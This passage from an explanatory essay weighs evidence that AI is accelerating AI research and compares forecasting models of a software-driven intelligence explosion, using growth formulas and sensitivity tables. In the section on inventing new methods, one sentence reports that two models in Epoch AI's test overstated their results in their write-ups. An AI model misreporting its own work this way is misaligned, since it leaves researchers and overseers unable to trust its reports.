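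A faster pace could have causes other than the automation of AI research. Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI had done little research. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. METR's baseline begins just before then, so it already includes most of that speedup, and the recent doubling is in addition to it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

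If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If chips provided half of the earlier progress and kept growing at the same rate, AI must have made software improve about 2.4 times as fast. This speed-up is near the bottom of the range of 2 to 32 that Davidson and Houlden use for full automation, and about half of AI 2027's multiplier for a superhuman coder.

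Comparing this with the threshold requires an assumption, here that AI's contribution built up over at least the 16 ECI points since February 2025. If the pace rises in proportion to research effort, effort has grown by 3% to 6% per point. If duplicated work weakens that link (λ = 0.6), the growth could be as high as 10% per point. Almost all of this range is below both the original 15% threshold and the 9% threshold that applies if software improves sixfold a year. But if most of AI's contribution came in the past year, it was spread over fewer points, so effort grew more per point.

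Doubling the pace would also fall far short of five orders of magnitude of effective compute in a year. At 15 ECI points per order of magnitude, that would be a gain of about 75 points. Models have recently gained about 12 points a year, including the contribution from hardware growth.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, said it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

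That last figure may explain why the company saw so little effect. If AI handles 12% of the work alone and saves no time on the rest, labour is 1.14 times as fast. With an α of 0.5, software then improves 7% faster, which would barely show up in an internal index. AI presumably does save some time on the other 88%, so the real gain should be larger.

A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true. Ideas get harder to find, so a lab needs growing research effort just to keep a steady pace. AI may now supply much of that growth, which would make it a major factor in the gains without making them arrive any faster. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened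 without figures for how fast Google DeepMind's staff and experimental compute have grown.

### Whether AI can invent new methods

All the measurements above mix routine work with discovery. A company could automate most of its engineering and still depend on people for new training methods, so several groups have directly tested how well AI can discover new methods.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI gave models a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are little evidence of whether they could invent it.

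A single task can't show how much AI contributes to discovery in general. The score also doesn't measure AI's share of research. A method that achieves 15% of the gain might be useless to a lab that already has something better, or the lab might combine dozens of such results into a large improvement.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises a second study, which gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both sets of results. The researchers call the findings tentative, and acknowledge that they are known for doubting explosive progress and that such tests rely heavily on the judgement of whoever runs them. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's tasks. *Our latest work* reports that none of them, including the two with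 the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

AI models do much better on tasks where a computer can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, and they are also improving on work that is hard to score. But a time horizon doesn't measure how much faster a research team works.

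Anthropic has also assessed research taste by comparing its models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. This suggests that the models' judgement is improving along with their engineering, but choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than coming up with a new line of research.

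Cunningham and colleagues allow for this unevenness in two ways. AI might accelerate in the narrow skills that improve algorithms, such as optimising code against a benchmark, without getting much better at the broader skills that matter to the economy. Or AI might improve only some of the algorithms a model depends on. Suppose training has two necessary stages that cost the same, and AI keeps making the first more efficient while the second stays the same. Efficiency growth would look explosive within the first stage, but total training cost could never fall by more than half. They call this a growth spurt. It would continue only if AI also learned to improve the second stage, where results are likely to be harder to check.

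## How much progress each model gives in the first year

Most of the models start from the day a company automates all of its AI research, which none has done yet. Their results are hard to compare because they are in different units: doublings of software, years of total progress, human-only years or dollars. Orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training efficiency are a workable common unit. At Aschenbrenner's trend, five OOMs equal ten years of software progress, which in Davidson and Houlden's terms is five years of total progress or 40 doublings of software.

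The models' estimates of first-year progress range from less than half an order of magnitude (OOM) to nearly all the progress possible from software. They assume chips stay fixed except where noted in the table.

| Model | The year starts with | Ordinary pace, OOMs a year | Speed-up at the start | r (λα in brackets) | Ceiling, OOMs | OOMs in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Automated researchers | 0.5 | 10× | Not stated | Beyond five | 5 |
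| Davidson and Houlden, median run | ASARA | 0.5 | 8× | 1.2, falling (0.3) | 11 | 4.4 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, median dates | Superhuman coder | 0.5 | 5× | 4, falling | Not set | 3 to 9 |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's December values | Superhuman AI researcher | 0.5 | 7× to 12× | 0.79 (0.25) | Not reached | 2.8 to 4.3 |
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation | 0.78 | None | 1.39 (1.4) | None | 1.1 |
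| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, smooth path | All software research and 5% of other research automated | 0.78 | None | Not stated | None | 0.85 |
| Whitfill and Wu, σ of 2.58 | 1,000 times the labour | 0.5 | 32× | Above 1 | 11 | Nearly 11 |
| Whitfill and Wu, σ of zero | 1,000 times the labour | 0.5 | None | 0 | 11 | 0.4 |
| Davidson's calculator, chips growing | Full automation | 0.5 | 3.3× | Below 1 | None | 1.7 |
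| GATE | No fixed date | 0.23 | Depends on spending | 0.28 | 4 | No direct figure |

Some of these figures rest on assumptions the modellers didn't make. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, not a rate of progress, so the figures in their rows also use λ, β and the ceiling from Davidson and Houlden. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the announcement of the AI Futures Model, forecasts milestone dates, so its figure comes from applying the model's feedback from research taste to the speed-up that a superhuman AI researcher would provide.

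Davidson and Houlden give a 57% chance of three years of total progress in one year and an 18% chance of ten. Interpolating linearly on the logarithm of the amount of progress gives about a 40% chance of five years. Davidson's earlier work gave smaller gains. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, his 2023 report gave a 65% chance of a software-only singularity after full automation, with a typical total gain of two to three orders of magnitude if one happened.

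Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* covers the case where r is below 1 but the company keeps buying chips. In this model, the feedback loop multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. Growing compute also lets an automated workforce expand faster than human staff does today. Davidson's quick best guess is that software would improve 3.3 times as fast, and AI as a whole 2.1 times as fast.

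### What can be converted from AI 2027 and GATE

Human-only years don't convert into orders of magnitude (OOMs) at the trend rate of half an OOM a year, because they assume a fixed staff and the trend comes from growing companies. At that rate, the 118 human-only years in the AI 2027 forecast would be 59 OOMs, far beyond any ceiling in these models. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they hadn't been thinking primarily in OOMs.

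Davidson and Houlden converted the forecast by ranking the AI systems against human researchers. They suppose that the median researcher at a frontier company is about the thousandth best in the world, so the best researcher is a thousandfold improvement in rank over the median. A superintelligent AI researcher is two more such steps past the best human, or a millionfold. ASARA matches only the average employee, whom they place about a hundredfold below the best. Going from ASARA to a superintelligent AI researcher is therefore a hundred-millionfold improvement, which Greenblatt guesses takes six OOMs of effective compute.

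Adding four orders of magnitude for full superintelligence gives a total of ten over the forecast's 13 months, or about nine in the first 12. Forethought's simulation gives a roughly 20% chance of a faster explosion, but that isn't the chance of the AI 2027 scenario, because the simulation doesn't estimate whether a superhuman coder will arrive in 2027.

The research multipliers give a much smaller number. They rise from 5 to 2,000, so research becomes 400 times as fast. If the pace rises with the 0.3 power of the number of researchers, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, that takes

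400^(1/0.3) ≈ 500 million times as many researchers

or about 29 doublings. That is only 3.6 OOMs, of which about three arrive in the first 12 months. So the same forecast is either well above Aschenbrenner's claim or well below it. The conversion by rank depends on Greenblatt's guess, and the conversion by speed depends on an exponent that nobody has measured well.

*GATE* has no equivalent of the first year after full automation, because its software progress depends on the planner's budget. By the time AI can do every task, software may already be close to its default ceiling. At most, one can derive an upper bound of less than one order of magnitude a year, and reaching that bound would require spending all of world output.

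### A formula for the time to any gain

If software has no ceiling, the equation from the first section gives the time to any gain without a simulation. Write g for the growth rate of software on the first day of full automation, and x for λα − β. With software starting at a level of 1,

dS/dt = g · S^(1+x)

Dividing both sides by S^(1+x) and integrating from 1 to F gives the time for software to improve F-fold:

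T = (1 − F^(−x)) / (x · g)

Here g is a continuous growth rate, so half an OOM a year means g = 1.15, and an eightfold speed-up raises it to 9.2. When x is zero, the formula becomes T = ln F / g, which is ordinary exponential growth. When x is positive, F^(−x) shrinks towards zero as F grows, so T stays below 1/(x·g), the time at which the equation reaches infinity.

For five orders of magnitude, F is 100,000. The next table uses a λα of 0.3 and assumes, for now, that the research workforce doubles whenever training efficiency doubles.

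| r | x | Initial speed-up 2 | Initial speed-up 8 | Initial speed-up 32 | Speed-up needed for five OOMs in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 20 years | 4.9 years | 15 months | 39× |
| 1 | 0 | 5 years | 15 months | 3.8 months | 10× |
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 3.8 years | 11 months | 2.9 months | 7.6× |
| 2.4 | 0.175 | 2.2 years | 6.5 months | 1.6 months | 4.3× |

The time needed for a given amount of progress is inversely proportional to the initial speed-up, so raising the speed-up from 2 to 32 cuts that time by a factor of 16, whatever r is. Raising r from 1 to 2.4 cuts it by a little over half. Even if improvements never became harder to find, five OOMs in a year would need an initial speed-up of about 2.8, so a high r can't make up for a very slow start.

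The initial speed-up needed for five OOMs of progress in a year is 10 if r is 1, but 39 if r is 0.6, which is above the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. So whether the one-year claim comes true depends mostly on the initial speed-up if r is at least about 1, but not if r is well below 1.

The required speed-up depends more on r under Davidson and Houlden's way of counting. They treat smarter AI as equivalent to more researchers, so the workforce doubles 40 times over five OOMs instead of 16.6 times, and F is 2^40. This gives the feedback longer to build up or die away. The required speed-up is still 10 when r is 1, but it falls to 5.4 when r is 1.2 and to 2 when r is 2.4. When r is 0.6, it rises to 460, which makes five OOMs in a year infeasible.

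### Changing one assumption at a time

The formula keeps r constant, whereas in the simulation r falls with every doubling. This difference affects the results long before software nears its ceiling. With a constant r of 1.2 and an initial speed-up of 8, Davidson and Houlden's way of counting gives five OOMs of progress in eight months and infinite progress three months later. With their step rule, five OOMs take 15 months.

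The next table uses the step rule and changes one input of the median run at a time. It also shows how far software gets before progress slows to its pre-automation rate of one doubling every three months.

| Change to the median run | OOMs in the first year | OOMs before the pace returns to normal | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 6.1 | 2.4 years |
| Initial speed-up of 2 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.6 years |
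| Initial speed-up of 32 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 1.4 years |
| r of 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 years |
| r of 2.4 | 10 | 10 | 7 months |
| Ceiling 6 OOMs away | 3.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 years |
| Ceiling 16 OOMs away | 5.2 | 8.1 | 2.8 years |
| σ of 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 years |
| σ of 1.25 | 10 | 10 | 3 months |

The initial speed-up affects the timing of progress much more than the total. Raising it from 2 to 32 multiplies the first year's progress by six, but increases total software progress before the pace returns to normal by less than half. In this model, doubling the speed-up makes the same progress happen twice as fast, so the first year with a speed-up of 16 contains the first two years of the median run, or 5.9 OOMs. In the comments on Forethought's paper, Davidson suggested doubling the speed-up as a stand-in for doubling the company's compute.

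r affects both columns strongly. At 0.6, an eightfold speed-up is nearly used up after a year, and at 2.4 software has almost reached its ceiling by then. So r also decides the one-year result in this simulation, not just what happens afterwards. It has time to do so because an eightfold speed-up already gets software through dozens of doublings in a year. With a speed-up of 2, there would be fewer than a dozen, and r would have much less effect on the first year.

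Of the parameters, the distance to the ceiling comes closest to affecting only how long progress continues. Moving the ceiling from 6 to 16 OOMs away doubles the total gain made before the pace returns to normal but raises the first year's gain by only about half. With the nearer ceiling, progress still doesn't reach five OOMs in a year, because r falls below 1 so early.

Because σ affects the initial speed-up as well as r, the rows for σ are based on a thousandfold jump in labour, with labour and compute given equal weight in today's research. When σ is 1, this jump gives the median speed-up of 8. When σ is 0.8, it speeds up progress only 3.6 times, and r drops to about 0.36 on the first day because chips are now the scarce input. When σ is 1.25, the speed-up is 16 and r starts at about 1.9. This modest change in σ raises the first year's progress from one OOM to ten, a larger difference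 than the full range of initial speed-ups produces.

### The baseline and the start of the year

A speed-up multiplies the ordinary pace of progress, so the faster that pace is, the smaller the speed-up needed to reach five OOMs. Estimates of the pace vary even more widely than the first section's figures suggest. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed for a given level fell 16- to 60-fold a year. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered only pretraining up to 2023, found a fall of about threefold a year.

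The next table shows the initial speed-up needed to gain five OOMs in a year at each trend. It uses the formula, with a λα of 0.3 and a workforce that grows in proportion to training efficiency.

| Yearly gain before automation | r of 0.6 | r of 1.2 | r of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 41× | 8.0× | 4.5× |
| 6× | 25× | 4.9× | 2.8× |
| 16× | 16× | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| 60× | 11× | 2.1× | 1.2× |

The bottom two rows of the table assume a starting pace so fast that the claim hardly requires an explosion, but they probably exaggerate that pace. They rely on MIRI's measurement of catch-up progress, meaning how quickly it becomes cheaper to reach a capability that some model already has. Followers can copy methods that the leader had to discover, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. A company in the middle of an explosion would be the leader, so it would not have these advantages.

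A faster trend also raises estimates of r, because they depend on the measured growth of software. If someone estimated an r of 1.2 using a trend of threefold a year, but the true trend was sixfold, the same research input would imply an r of nearly 2. The required speed-up would then fall from 8 to 3.1, instead of to the 4.9 in the table, which holds r fixed and so understates how much the baseline matters.

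Davidson and Houlden's eightfold speed-up is relative to the pace of progress between 2020 and 2024. If software at Anthropic is already improving about twice as fast as before, as METR's estimate suggests, the remaining speed-up might be only about fourfold. Applying the full eightfold speed-up to a trend measured in 2026 would count the same help from AI twice.

The amount of progress in a year also depends on when the year begins. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, a year that begins nearly seven months after full automation contains more than five OOMs of progress, compared with 1.1 in the first 12 months. Any model in which progress keeps accelerating towards infinity has some year with five OOMs. The first year is therefore a stricter test, and a more useful one for judging how much warning full automation would give.

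The first year brings less progress if we start counting before AI research is fully automated. In Forethought's gradual version, the speed-up builds over five years. If the pace rises by the same percentage every year, from 1.1 to eight times normal, and ideas get no harder to find, the first of those years brings 0.7 OOM and the last brings 3.3. Much of the explosion would then happen before full automation.

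### Disagreements about numbers and about structure

These models differ partly in their estimates of how fast software was improving before automation, how much an automated workforce would speed it up, and how far away the ceiling is, all of which are uncertain. They also differ in what their equations count, which can lead to opposite forecasts from the same evidence.

One difference between the models is what counts as labour. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, better software immediately supplies more researchers. Removing that link while keeping everything else, including the eightfold speed-up, reduces the first year's gain from 4.4 orders of magnitude to 1.4. GATE lacks the link because it measures research in dollars. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer Davidson's approach. They also think GATE's ceiling of a 10,000-fold gain is far too low, but raising it would not restore the missing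 feedback from software to research.

Researchers disagree about whether labour can replace compute partly because they use different values of σ, but Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same companies by defining compute in two ways. A more precise σ under either definition won't bring the forecasts together until researchers agree on whether an automated workforce would run short of raw computation or of near-frontier experiments.

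The third structural question is how many extra researchers a smarter AI is worth. In the comments on the paper, Davidson gave an example in which a researcher one standard deviation above average contributes as much as tripling the number of researchers, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He assumed that each further standard deviation multiplies the pace by 1.5 again, even far above the human range. Another commenter objected to combining so many kinds of improvement into one quantity called software, and wanted at least to separate efficiency from quality.

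Davidson and Houlden double r to allow for more capable AI. Without that adjustment, r would start at about 0.6, software would double half as often, and the first year would bring 2.1 OOMs instead of 4.4. If capability counted for twice as much as they assume, r would start at 2.4 and the first year would bring about ten OOMs. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a higher r of 4, which they attribute mainly to how they account for capability. Even precise measurements of how cheaply a company can reproduce last year's models can't determine how large this adjustment should be.
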